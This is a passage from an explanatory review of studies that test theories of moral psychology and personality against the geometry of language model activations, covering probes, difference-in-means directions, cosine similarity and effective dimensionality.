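# Testing theories of moral psychology against the geometry of language model representations

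## What the psychological theories predict and how model activations are read

Moral psychologists study how people judge right and wrong. They disagree about whether those judgments are organized around a handful of separate concerns, a circle of competing values, or a single concern with harm. Personality psychologists similarly disagree about how many dimensions it takes to describe someone's character. Both fields have relied mostly on questionnaires, ratings of other people and anthropological records.

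Since 2025, several research groups have looked for the same structures inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models learn to predict text from huge collections of human writing, and they turn every sentence they process into long lists of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space and compare where sentences about cruelty, cheating and disobedience lie. If a theory of morality describes a pattern found throughout human language, its categories might show up in that arrangement. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to weigh the view that morality has many parts against the view that it comes down to harm.

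### Theories of moral judgment

The most widely used map of morality is Moral Foundations Theory. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed its original list in 2004, after reviewing anthropological and evolutionary work, and Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, explain the idea with an analogy to taste. Every human tongue has the same few kinds of taste receptor, yet cuisines differ enormously. In the same way, they hold, people everywhere start life prepared to learn the same few moral concerns, and each culture builds its own morality on top of them. The original list has five foundations, each tied to a problem that human ancestors faced for a very long time:

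- care/harm: protecting children
- fairness/cheating: gaining from two-way partnerships
- loyalty/betrayal: forming cohesive coalitions
- authority/subversion: getting along within hierarchies
- sanctity/degradation, also known as purity: avoiding disease

Graham and colleagues left the number of foundations open, writing that it might be 5, 27, 74 or 122 and committing only to there being more than one. Haidt had already suggested liberty/oppression as a sixth foundation in 2012. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used questionnaire data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward in line with merit or contribution). A person can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. "Six foundations" can therefore mean either the list that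 adds liberty or the list that divides fairness, and studies of language models have used both.

The theory also sorts the foundations into groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are "binding" because they hold groups and institutions together. Atari and colleagues note that in the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

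The main opposing view denies that separate foundations exist as psychological mechanisms. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) give the example of a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. Readers judge at once that he did something wrong, although they have no idea what gishing is. They recognize an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. Schein and Gray call this pair the "dyad" and define harm as the perception of it. Harm in this sense comes in degrees, and the more an act seems to fit the pattern, the more immoral it seems. Norm violations and bad feelings also play a part in moral judgment, but in this theory perceived harm separates the immoral from the merely odd or disgusting. The theory holds that people who condemn what other psychologists describe as harmless violations of purity also see a victim, whether a soul, a family or a nation.

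Schein and Gray accept loyalty, purity and social order as real varieties of value, and they do not claim that all wrongs are alike. They compare the foundations to genres of music, which are useful categories but not separate causes. In a more recent review, *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2024) likewise argue that people build perceptions of harm out of intention, causation and suffering, and that many values can arise from one kind of moral mind because culture shapes those perceptions.

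Like Moral Foundations Theory, morality-as-cooperation divides morality into several domains, but it derives them from game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction. In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) identify seven recurring problems of cooperation and match each to a moral domain. Helping relatives corresponds to family values, coordination to group loyalty, and social exchange to reciprocity. Contests over resources correspond to two domains, bravery for those who display strength and deference for those who yield. Bargaining over something divisible corresponds to fairness, and respect for prior possession to property rights. The theory predicts that how strongly people endorse each domain will vary independently of the other six.

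They also predict that care and purity will not form domains, because neither corresponds to a specific type of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, a companion study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) object that "care" is a generic word that lumps together helpful behaviors with different origins. So the two pluralist theories disagree partly about which categories are real, and counting categories will not resolve that disagreement.

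### Values and personality

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, first published in 1992, covers more than morality, including achievement, power and independence alongside concern for others. Its distinctive claim is that values lie around a circle, or circumplex, on which neighboring values support each other and opposite values conflict. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) looks for this circle in language models. It gives benevolence and universalism (roughly, concern for people close to us and concern for everyone) as values that reinforce each other, and self-direction and conformity as values that conflict. Because the circle is continuous, the number of values depends on how finely it is divided. Schwartz's refined version names 19, and *Steering Geometry* uses a later list of 20.

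One long tradition in personality psychology starts from the words people use to describe each other. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1936 list of about 18,000 terms. Over the next half-century, psychologists collected ratings of many people on such words and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying dimension, or factor. The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Work across languages also produced a six-factor alternative, HEXACO, whose main addition is a factor for honesty and humility.

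Another tradition studies the impressions people form of others. In 1968 Rosenberg and colleagues analyzed judgments of which traits go together and found two main axes, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Later psychologists renamed them warmth and competence. Geng and colleagues regard the two axes and the five factors as descriptions at different levels of organization rather than competing accounts. This seems right, because summarizing someone as warm but incompetent leaves room for finer distinctions.

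### Activations, directions and angles

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer is called an activation. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. The larger OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

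A model produces activations for every token in a text, and researchers reduce these to a single activation in different ways. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averages over all the tokens of a sentence. Yu and colleagues use only the last token. Geng and colleagues ask the model to respond to a situation in character, for instance as someone cunning, and average over the tokens of its reply, so they measure the model while it is writing rather than reading.

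The version of the model also matters. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to act as an assistant, often with human feedback on its answers. Base models give a cleaner test of what human writing contains, because an instruction-tuned model also reflects whatever its developer trained into it afterwards. Reblitz-Richardson studies three base models, and Geng and colleagues study one instruction-tuned model. Yu and colleagues examine seven models in both versions, and Abootorabi and colleagues also compare the two versions.

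A toy example shows how researchers get from activations to geometry. Suppose a model used only three numbers per text, and suppose the average activations at some layer were these:

- neutral sentences: (1, 1, 1)
- sentences about cruelty: (4, 5, 1)
- sentences about cheating: (1, 5, 4)

Subtracting the neutral average leaves (3, 4, 0) for cruelty and (0, 4, 3) for cheating. Each of these arrows has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). These unit vectors are the directions for cruelty and cheating, and the method is the difference in means. (The main alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, and take its weights as the direction.)

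To score a new sentence, one multiplies its activation by a direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A sentence with activation (3, 4, 1) scores 5.0 on cruelty and 3.8 on cheating, while the neutral average scores 1.4 on both. The sentence therefore looks like a moral sentence, and more like one about cruelty than cheating.

Applying the same multiplication to two directions gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. All of that similarity comes from the middle number, the shared component, which rises for both kinds of wrong. The first and third numbers distinguish cruelty from cheating.

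Now suppose the researcher contrasts cruelty with cheating instead of with neutral text. The cruelty arrow becomes (3, 0, −3), the cheating arrow becomes (−3, 0, 3), and their cosine is −1. The model and the sentences are the same, but two similar directions have become exact opposites because the subtraction removed what they share. Published studies differ in what they subtract, so a cosine from one does not mean the same thing as a cosine from another. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts each moral sentence with a matched neutral one. Yu and colleagues contrast each foundation with the remaining foundations or with breaches of convention. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of their value directions before measuring any angles.

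Two random directions in three-dimensional space often lie fairly close together, but in a space of 2,048 dimensions their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore far above chance, even though it sounds low. A right angle between two directions is unremarkable, since unrelated directions are roughly perpendicular.

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so that a text's position along a direction tracks how strongly the concept is present. Some striking findings support it, such as a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, cited by Reblitz-Richardson, that a single direction governs whether instruction-tuned models refuse a request. But the hypothesis is still a working assumption for moral concepts, and it could fail for some of them. If the activations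 for sentences about loyalty formed a ring around those for neutral sentences, the two averages would coincide and subtracting one from the other would give no direction, even though a more flexible method could easily tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

### From theories to geometry

The psychologists made claims about people and no predictions about activation spaces, so the predictions in the table are translations of their theories. Researchers who study language models made several of these translations, and the rest follow by the same reasoning.

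| Theory | Claim about people | Prediction for directions in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dyadic morality | People condemn acts to the degree that they perceive harm | One dominant axis, with cosines near 1 between all kinds of wrong |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Morality rests on five or six foundations in two groups | Five or six distinct but correlated directions, with higher cosines within the individualizing and binding groups than between them |
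| Morality-as-cooperation | Endorsement of seven domains varies independently | Seven roughly independent directions, with no coherent direction for care or purity |
| Schwartz's value circle | Compatible values are neighbors and conflicting values are opposites | About two dimensions, however many values one names, with cosines falling steadily from neighbors to opposites |
| Big Five | Five factors describe personality | Five roughly independent dimensions |
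| HEXACO | Six factors describe personality | Six roughly independent dimensions |
| Warmth and competence | Two axes organize impressions of people | Two leading dimensions among the directions for many traits |

The row for Schwartz gives the most exact prediction. Abootorabi and colleagues place his 20 values around a circle at equal steps of 18 degrees and take the cosine of the angle between any two as their expected similarity. Immediate neighbors should have a cosine of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and values ten steps apart −1. A circle needs only two dimensions, so placing 200 values on it instead of 20 would not add another. The 20 positions sum to zero, so the prediction applies only to what remains after the component shared by all the values is removed. Schwartz's theory gives the order of the values around the circle, but Abootorabi and colleagues added the assumption that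 they are equally spaced.

For the moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three possible patterns. In "collapse", all the directions converge on one and the average cosine between them approaches 1. In "isolation", the directions are at right angles and the average approaches 0. In "integration", the average lies in between, and the cosines vary in ways that reflect known relations among the foundations. Moral Foundations Theory predicts integration, because the human evidence, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, shows several correlated dimensions. Which pattern counts as a success also depends on which foundations are grouped as individualizing and which as binding, and this grouping is less settled than the table suggests. Reblitz-Richardson counts liberty as individualizing, and Abootorabi and colleagues, using the revised list, count proportionality as binding.

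Dyadic morality is the hardest theory to turn into a fair prediction. Yu and colleagues take it to predict that a model will represent the foundations along a single axis, and the table uses this reading. This is a strong reading, because someone who thinks of the foundations as genres could expect a model to distinguish them, as it presumably distinguishes jazz from opera, and would look instead for a large shared component. A single axis would also not be enough to confirm the theory, because the axis might track general moral relevance or unpleasantness rather than harm.

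The personality rows have the opposite weakness. The Big Five would lead us to expect five directions at right angles, but five unrelated topics would also produce this pattern in a space of thousands of dimensions. A demanding test needs many more traits than factors, to check whether hundreds of trait directions lie mostly within a few dimensions.

The two columns of the table also describe different kinds of structure. Factors in psychology usually describe how people differ from each other. When Curry and colleagues predict that their domains vary independently, they mean that how much someone cares about property is a poor predictor of how much that person cares about family. The angle between two directions in a single model instead measures how similarly that model encodes two topics. The two structures may well match if people's attitudes shape how they write, but that is a substantive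 assumption. Geng and colleagues narrow the gap by using human data that also concern concepts. They correlate people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, which shows which traits people think go together.

Researchers can mean four things when they report that a psychological structure is "in" a model, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Can each category be read off? A probe may separate sentences about betrayal from neutral sentences with perfect accuracy simply by detecting that they are about morality. Success for every foundation is therefore compatible with every moral theory in the table.
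- How many dimensions do the categories span? The answer can rule out a single axis. It cannot show that the categories are the right ones, because six arbitrary topics would also spread over several dimensions.
- Do the categories stand in the predicted relations? The two groups of foundations and the circle of values are claims of this kind, and a model could keep all the categories distinct while arranging them quite differently.
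- Does the model use the directions? An activation can contain information that has no effect on the output. To find out, researchers turn to steering: they add a direction to the activations while the model runs and watch whether its answers change.

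## Reading one moral category off the activations

The most basic question about a moral category is whether a researcher can read it off a model's activations. Decodability is a probe's accuracy at predicting the category's label from those activations, on texts the probe was not trained on. For a foundation such as care, the label usually separates texts about harm or protection from texts with no moral content. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

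### Training and testing a probe

Reblitz-Richardson follows the standard procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, expanded hand-written examples into a pool of 1,200 sentence pairs, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. "She betrayed the woman", for example, goes with "She greeted the woman". Automatic filters and a second round of judging by a language model then removed poor pairs. Reblitz-Richardson drew 240 pairs from the pool, 40 for each of six foundations (the list that includes liberty), and did the following for every foundation at every layer:

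1. Split the 40 pairs into 32 for training and 8 for testing, which gives 64 training sentences and 16 test sentences.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average the activations of its tokens.
3. Train the probe, which has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in an OLMo-2 1B activation, plus a constant. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is moral. Training adjusts the weights over 50 passes through the 64 sentences, so that the probabilities move toward the correct labels.
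4. Freeze the weights and count how many of the 16 test sentences the probe classifies correctly.

A probe's results depend heavily on the neutral sentences. If the moral sentences described people and the neutral ones described furniture, a probe could score perfectly by detecting people. Neutral sentences that have moral content also cause problems. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion paper on the same 240 pairs, reports that an early version of the data included some of these, and that the results for liberty were unstable until they were removed.

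### Two directions from the same sentences

Dividing a trained probe's 2,048 weights by their overall length gives a direction perpendicular to the boundary between "moral" and "neutral". Reblitz-Richardson found that the cosine between this direction and the difference in means for the same foundation was only about 0.7, an angle of roughly 45 degrees, even though both were computed from the same sentences.

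A probe's weights differ from the difference in means because a probe is trained only to sort sentences correctly, so it relies less on numbers that vary a lot for irrelevant reasons. In the toy model with three numbers per text, subtracting the neutral average left (3, 4, 0) for cruelty and (0, 4, 3) for cheating, with a cosine of 0.64. Suppose the middle number, which rises for both kinds of wrong, also fluctuates from sentence to sentence with a variance of 4, while the other two have a variance of 1. If the three fluctuate independently and follow bell curves, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance. The weights become (3, 1, 0) for cruelty and (0, 1, 3) for cheating, and their cosine falls to 0.1. The averages haven't changed, so the difference in means still includes all of the component that the two categories share, but the classifier's weights shrink it.

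If all three numbers had the same variance, the two methods would agree. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes the difference in means as a special case of linear discriminant analysis, a classical classifier, in which the data spread equally in every direction. Real activations spread more in some directions than in others. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a related problem with logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe. When a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that partly overlaps with it, the trained probe tilts away from the overlap and misses the direction of truth.

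The choice between probe weights and differences in means affects how similar the six moral foundation directions are. At layer 0, the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between them is 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences in means. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is much the same as for the toy example. Differences in means capture more of a component common to all moral content, while probe weights capture more of what is specific to each foundation.

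Part of the gap may be noise, though. Random error pushes the cosine between two estimated directions toward zero, and trained weights are probably noisier than simple averages. To check how stable the probe directions were, Reblitz-Richardson redrew the 32 training pairs at random 200 times, with repeats allowed, and retrained the probe each time. At layer 0, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.79 with the original ones, below the study's threshold of 0.8. From layer 6 onward, nearly all the directions passed the threshold.

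The two estimators measure different things, and neither is uniquely correct. The weights show how best to tell care from neutral text, while the mean difference shows how activations change on average when a text concerns care. The mean difference seems closer to what a psychologist would want to compare across categories, but it also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. Matched pairs reduce this problem because subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences in a pair share.

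Reblitz-Richardson tried a third method, which finds the direction along which the 32 differences between paired sentences vary most. That direction accounted for only 8 to 11% of the variation and classified sentences poorly. Thirty-two pairs are probably too few for this method.

### How well the foundations can be read off

In OLMo-2 1B, the probes for all six foundations reach 100% accuracy at some layer, and the authority probe does so at all 16 layers. The lowest score is 87.5%, for care at layer 1. Even at layer 0, four probes have perfect scores, and those for loyalty and sanctity each misclassify one sentence. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a related model that sends each token through a few of its 64 specialized subnetworks, the probes start somewhat lower, with some early scores of 81%, but all six also reach 100%.

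With only 16 test sentences, these figures are imprecise. One mistake lowers a score by about 6 percentage points, so the small differences between foundations are not meaningful. A perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, since a probe that accurate would still get all 16 sentences right about one time in 40. The results from the 16 layers are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same test sentences. Still, luck cannot explain near-perfect scores for all six foundations, and Reblitz-Richardson claims only that the foundations are easy to decode.

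The test sentences also came from the same generator as the training sentences. To test the directions on other material, Reblitz-Richardson applied them to 300 short dilemmas, again each paired with a neutral text. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. On average, the moral text scored higher than its partner in more than 90% of pairs. But the cutoffs that the probes had learned from single sentences did not carry over. When the probes used them to label each text on its own, those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance.

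Yu and colleagues ran a harder test. They began with two instruction-tuned models in January 2026 and expanded the study to 14 models by November. Each of their directions is the difference in mean activations between short scenarios that illustrate a foundation and scenarios that merely breach a social convention, with a little over 200 of each. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote most of the scenarios by expanding a published set of 130, and human experts reviewed the results. Yu and colleagues then scored Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with a single foundation. They had not used these posts to build the directions, so good results would mean that a direction found in tidy invented scenarios also detects the foundation in what people write online.

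With seven base models and five foundations there are 35 combinations, and in all 35 the posts about a foundation score higher than non-moral posts. The separation is small, however. Yu and colleagues report it in two ways:

- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post. Chance is 0.5, and all 35 combinations exceed 0.55. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averages 0.661 across foundations. The median across models is 0.611 for authority, the most separable foundation, and 0.562 for loyalty, the least.
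- The standardized distance measures how far apart the two sets of scores lie, in units of the typical spread within a set. It ranges from 0.16 to 0.71.

If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would sort an even mix of posts with about 62% accuracy at an AUC of 0.661 and about 54% at 0.562.

Even these numbers are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer where that model and foundation did best on the same Reddit posts. The selection also excluded layers where the direction pointed the wrong way, so that posts about a foundation scored lower than non-moral posts. This happened in 33% of cases across the layers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the selection excluded these cases, 35 successes out of 35 are weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen2.5-7B is the strongest case, since its separation grows steadily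 from layer to layer for all five foundations, with no reversals.

Instruction tuning has no consistent effect on separability. At the base models' best layers, it increased the standardized distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the distance for every foundation in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. It also made the Llama directions more dependable, cutting reversals to 3 or 4%.

The near-perfect accuracy in one study is compatible with the AUC of about 0.6 in the other. Reddit posts are messier than matched sentences, human labels contain errors, and Yu and colleagues use the last token instead of an average over all tokens. They also fit nothing to the Reddit posts, and a probe trained on some of the posts would probably classify the rest better. Reblitz-Richardson's figures show how accurate classification can be under favorable conditions, while those of Yu and colleagues show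 how well a single direction still classifies very different material.

### Why high accuracy is easy to get

In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 2,049 points in any way, barring unlucky arrangements. A linear probe could therefore fit the labels of all 64 of Reblitz-Richardson's training sentences even if they were assigned by coin toss. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found the same problem in an image-recognition network, where probes, each trained on 100 images, perfectly separated all 148 concepts tested. Only accuracy on held-out data therefore counts as evidence.

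Held-out accuracy needs a baseline too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing it with the probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels. In their real task, probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The flexible probe was evidently good at memorizing words, so its high score on the real task was weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

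The control-task score depends on the activations as well as the probe's ability to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary labels also fell sharply when the probe read a randomly initialized model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives every word a fixed tag, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. The gap between the real-task and control-task scores is better treated as a rough warning than as an exact correction.

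A control that assigns random labels to whole moral sentences would almost guarantee a test accuracy of about 50%, because a new sentence's random label can't be predicted from its content. A more informative control would assign random labels to the key verbs, so that a probe could succeed by recognizing verbs from training. The companion paper by Reblitz-Richardson describes but does not run a similar check, which holds out every pair containing a given word such as "betray".

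Another baseline is an untrained model, which is available for OLMo-2 1B because Ai2 publishes versions saved before and during training. Reblitz-Richardson found that foundation probes on the untrained version averaged 51% accuracy over layers 6 to 15, and that accuracy rose to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. The information therefore comes from the model's training. However, the untrained model scores between 62.5% and 75% when the best layer is chosen for each foundation. With 16 test sentences and 16 layers to choose from, luck alone can produce such scores, so best-layer figures are hard to trust when the effects are small.

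The most serious worry about these data is that vocabulary alone could account for the high accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson reports that a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains, with no language model, reaches 86% on the 240 pairs. A model that encoded only the presence of words like "betrayed" would do well on this test, which would also explain why accuracy is so high at the first layer.

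To test for more than the effect of single words, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which the main verb stays the same and the moral difference depends on context. For example, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him, and someone gives the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. The pairs fall into four types according to what changes (motive, target, consequence or role). A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth averaged 85%, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier.

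This is good evidence that the activations reflect how words combine into a morally better or worse act. It does not show this for each foundation separately, because the harder pairs are not sorted by foundation and compare good acts with bad ones rather than moral text with neutral text. Many of the better acts also include a more pleasant word ("protect", "safe", "innocent"), so emotional tone may explain some of the success.

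A probe can classify new examples accurately by detecting cues that correlate with a concept, such as a field or a fence in pictures of horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe to detect horses, collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe to detect those pictures. They repeated this for all 148 concepts. The second probes were trained without any positive examples of their concepts, yet they detected them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. A probe for a moral category might similarly detect conflict or bad feeling instead of the category itself.

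### Detecting morality and telling its kinds apart

A probe that perfectly separates texts about care from neutral text may be detecting wrongdoing in general. For example, a model might have one number that rises from 0 to 1 whenever a text describes any kind of wrongdoing, and nothing else that distinguishes cruelty from cheating or disobedience. If six probes were trained on this model, each to separate one foundation from neutral text, all six would score 100% by using that same number, but they would do no better than chance at telling care from fairness.

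Reblitz-Richardson's accuracies cannot rule this out, because no probe ever meets the other five foundations. To find out what a probe has picked up, one can test it on the others in a cross-decoding table, with a row for each foundation used in training and a column for each foundation used in testing. Adding probes trained directly on one foundation against another would separate the main possibilities. For care and fairness, the expected accuracies in idealized cases would be these:

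| What the activations encode | Care probe on care vs. neutral | Care probe on fairness vs. neutral | Probe trained on care vs. fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing in general only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Care and fairness separately, with nothing in common | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| A shared component plus specific ones | 100% | between 50% and 100% | 100% |

Reblitz-Richardson's accuracies fill in the first column, which is identical in all three cases. The cosines between the directions help, since probes that all read one number in the same way would have cosines near 1. But they cannot replace the table, because noise alone can make directions differ, and a probe can classify another foundation's sentences perfectly despite a modest cosine if the shared component is large compared with the variation between sentences. In the last column, a probe could separate fairness from care by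 topic, without any moral distinction, if the fairness sentences mention exams and money while the care sentences mention injuries. A fair comparison would match the foundations to each other on topic, as well as matching each to neutral text.

Yu and colleagues come closer to testing whether activations distinguish one foundation from another. For every pair of foundations, they projected Reddit posts onto a direction that contrasts the two, and again took the best layer. Some pairs separate clearly, such as sanctity and authority, which have a standardized distance of 0.82 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Loyalty and authority hardly separate, with a distance of 0.07 in that model and at most 0.27 across all 14 models, even though authority is the easiest of the five foundations to tell apart from non-moral text in the base models.

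## How many dimensions a set of moral categories spans

If a model represented only wrongdoing in general, its probe directions for the moral foundations would nearly coincide, whereas they would diverge if it represented the foundations separately. Counting the dimensions they span should therefore help to decide between a theory with one moral axis and one with several.

Six directions can span one to six dimensions. With real data they never span exactly one, because each direction is estimated from a few dozen sentences and random error alone makes the six differ. Researchers therefore measure effective dimensionality, the number of dimensions that the directions occupy to a meaningful degree. Two formulas for it are common, and one decision made before applying them can change the result from 1 to 5.

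### Principal components and how to count them

The six directions can be drawn as arrows of length 1 that start from the same point. Projecting the arrows onto a line through that point and adding up the squared lengths of the projections gives a total for that line. The first principal component is the line with the largest total, which makes it the closest line to the arrows overall. Each later component is the line with the largest total among those at right angles to all the earlier components. A component's total is its eigenvalue, written λ. Because every arrow has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to 6.

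Two formulas turn the list of k eigenvalues into a single number:

- The 90% count is the smallest number of components that together hold at least 90% of the total. In symbols, it is the smallest m for which (λ₁ + … + λₘ) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ) ≥ 0.9.
- The participation ratio is (λ₁ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²).

If three eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is 3. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one component dominates. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero. When one of several equal eigenvalues shrinks, the ratio falls gradually, while the rank stays the same until that eigenvalue reaches zero. The 90% count changes in whole steps and depends on an arbitrary cutoff, so *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*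 (2020) uses the participation ratio instead.

The most important decision is whether to first subtract the average of the six directions from each of them. This step, mean-centring, is standard for describing how points in a set differ from each other. For example, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compares a model's activations under 1,000 different character descriptions, and centres the data so that a shift common to all the characters will not affect the result. With moral directions, though, centring removes the common part, which is needed to tell whether the six are really one.

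### Six directions with equal cosines

Suppose every pair of the six directions has the same cosine, c. The first principal component then points along their average and has an eigenvalue of 1 + 5c. The other five eigenvalues are all 1 − c, so the participation ratio is 6 / (1 + 5c²).

| Cosine of every pair | Share of the first component | Participation ratio | 90% count | 90% count after centring |
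|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 38% | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.62 | 68% | 2.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 96% | 1.1 | 1 | 5 |

Without centring, both measures fall as the directions get closer together. After centring, the count is 5 in every row. For any c below 1, subtracting the average reduces the first eigenvalue to zero and leaves the other five at 1 − c. Those five are equal, so each holds 20% of the remaining total and all five are needed to pass 90%. The participation ratio after centring is also 5, so both measures are the same for six directions only 18 degrees apart as for six at right angles.

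### Five dimensions at every layer

Reblitz-Richardson reports that the 90% count after centring is 5 at every layer of OLMo-2 1B (16 layers), OLMoE-1B-7B (16 layers) and OLMo-2 7B (32 layers). Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that 5 is the maximum for six centred directions and that six random directions also reach it, so one cannot tell from the count whether the foundations are related to each other.

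Contrary to the paper's claim, the last row of the table shows that a count of 5 does not rule out collapse onto a single direction. Six noisy estimates of the same direction would also score 5, because removing their average leaves only the errors, and random errors spread over all the available dimensions.

The evidence against collapse is the low cosine between probe directions, which averages 0.26 at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, with the 15 individual values running from 0.19 to 0.33. Without centring, these values give a participation ratio of 4.4, compared with 1.1 for nearly identical directions and 6 for unrelated ones. The first component's share, averaged over layers 6 to 15, is 38%, compared with 18% for random directions. Both measures follow from the cosines, so they add no further evidence. Reblitz-Richardson points out that when the cosines are roughly equal, the first component's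 share is (1 + 5c)/6, where c is the average cosine. The participation ratio depends only on the average squared cosine.

The centred count rules out a partial merger. If loyalty and authority nearly coincided while the other four foundations stayed apart, one of the five remaining eigenvalues would be close to zero and the count would drop from 5 to 4. With all the other cosines at 0.26, the count would drop once the cosine between loyalty and authority passed about 0.64. At layer 15, loyalty and authority are the closest pair, with a cosine of 0.42.

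A count of 5 means little, as the early training of OLMo-2 1B shows. Reblitz-Richardson measured the six directions in 37 saved versions of the model, from before training to step 36,000, and averaged the cosines over layers 6 to 15. The last column below gives the result of applying the formula for equal cosines to these averages.

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Average cosine | 90% count after centring | Implied participation ratio |
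|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.06 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.18 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 87% | 0.31 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 0.34 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 36,000 | about 97% | 0.29 | 5 | 4.2 |

In the untrained model, the probes perform at chance, but the count is already 5 and the participation ratio is close to its maximum. This is because probes fitted to meaningless differences have unrelated, nearly perpendicular directions. Training lowers the dimensionality because the six directions come to share a component. Most of this drop happens in the first 2,000 steps, and accuracy later rises another ten points. After those steps, the cosine falls from 0.34 to 0.29, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the foundations slowly become more distinct.

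Noise can inflate the measured dimensionality of a trained model as well. Suppose there were only one moral direction, and each of the six estimates had a cosine of 0.7 with it. If their errors were unrelated, the estimates would have a cosine of 0.49 with each other and a participation ratio of 2.7 rather than 1. Noise alone would lower the cosine between estimates to 0.26 if each had a cosine of about 0.51 with the true direction. Reblitz-Richardson's resampling check found cosines of a little over 0.8 in the later layers, which suggests less noise than this. But the resampled sets reuse sentences from the original set, so these cosines are higher than they would be with new sentences.

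A stricter check estimates each direction twice, from separate texts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this for 1,036 concepts by splitting each concept's stories into two halves. In all three models tested, every concept's distance to its nearest neighbor is more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Each half had 500 stories on each side of the contrast. Reblitz-Richardson had 40 sentence pairs per foundation, so a similar split would leave 20 pairs in each half.

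### How the choice of contrast sets the cosine

If the cosine is the evidence, what the researcher subtracts to get each direction matters a great deal. Suppose that each foundation's average activation, minus the average for matched neutral text, is the sum of a shared part and a specific part. Suppose also that the specific parts all have the same length and are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between two foundations is then the squared length of the shared part divided by the squared length of the whole. If the shared part accounts for 26% of the squared length, the cosine is 0.26, and at 95% it is 0.95.

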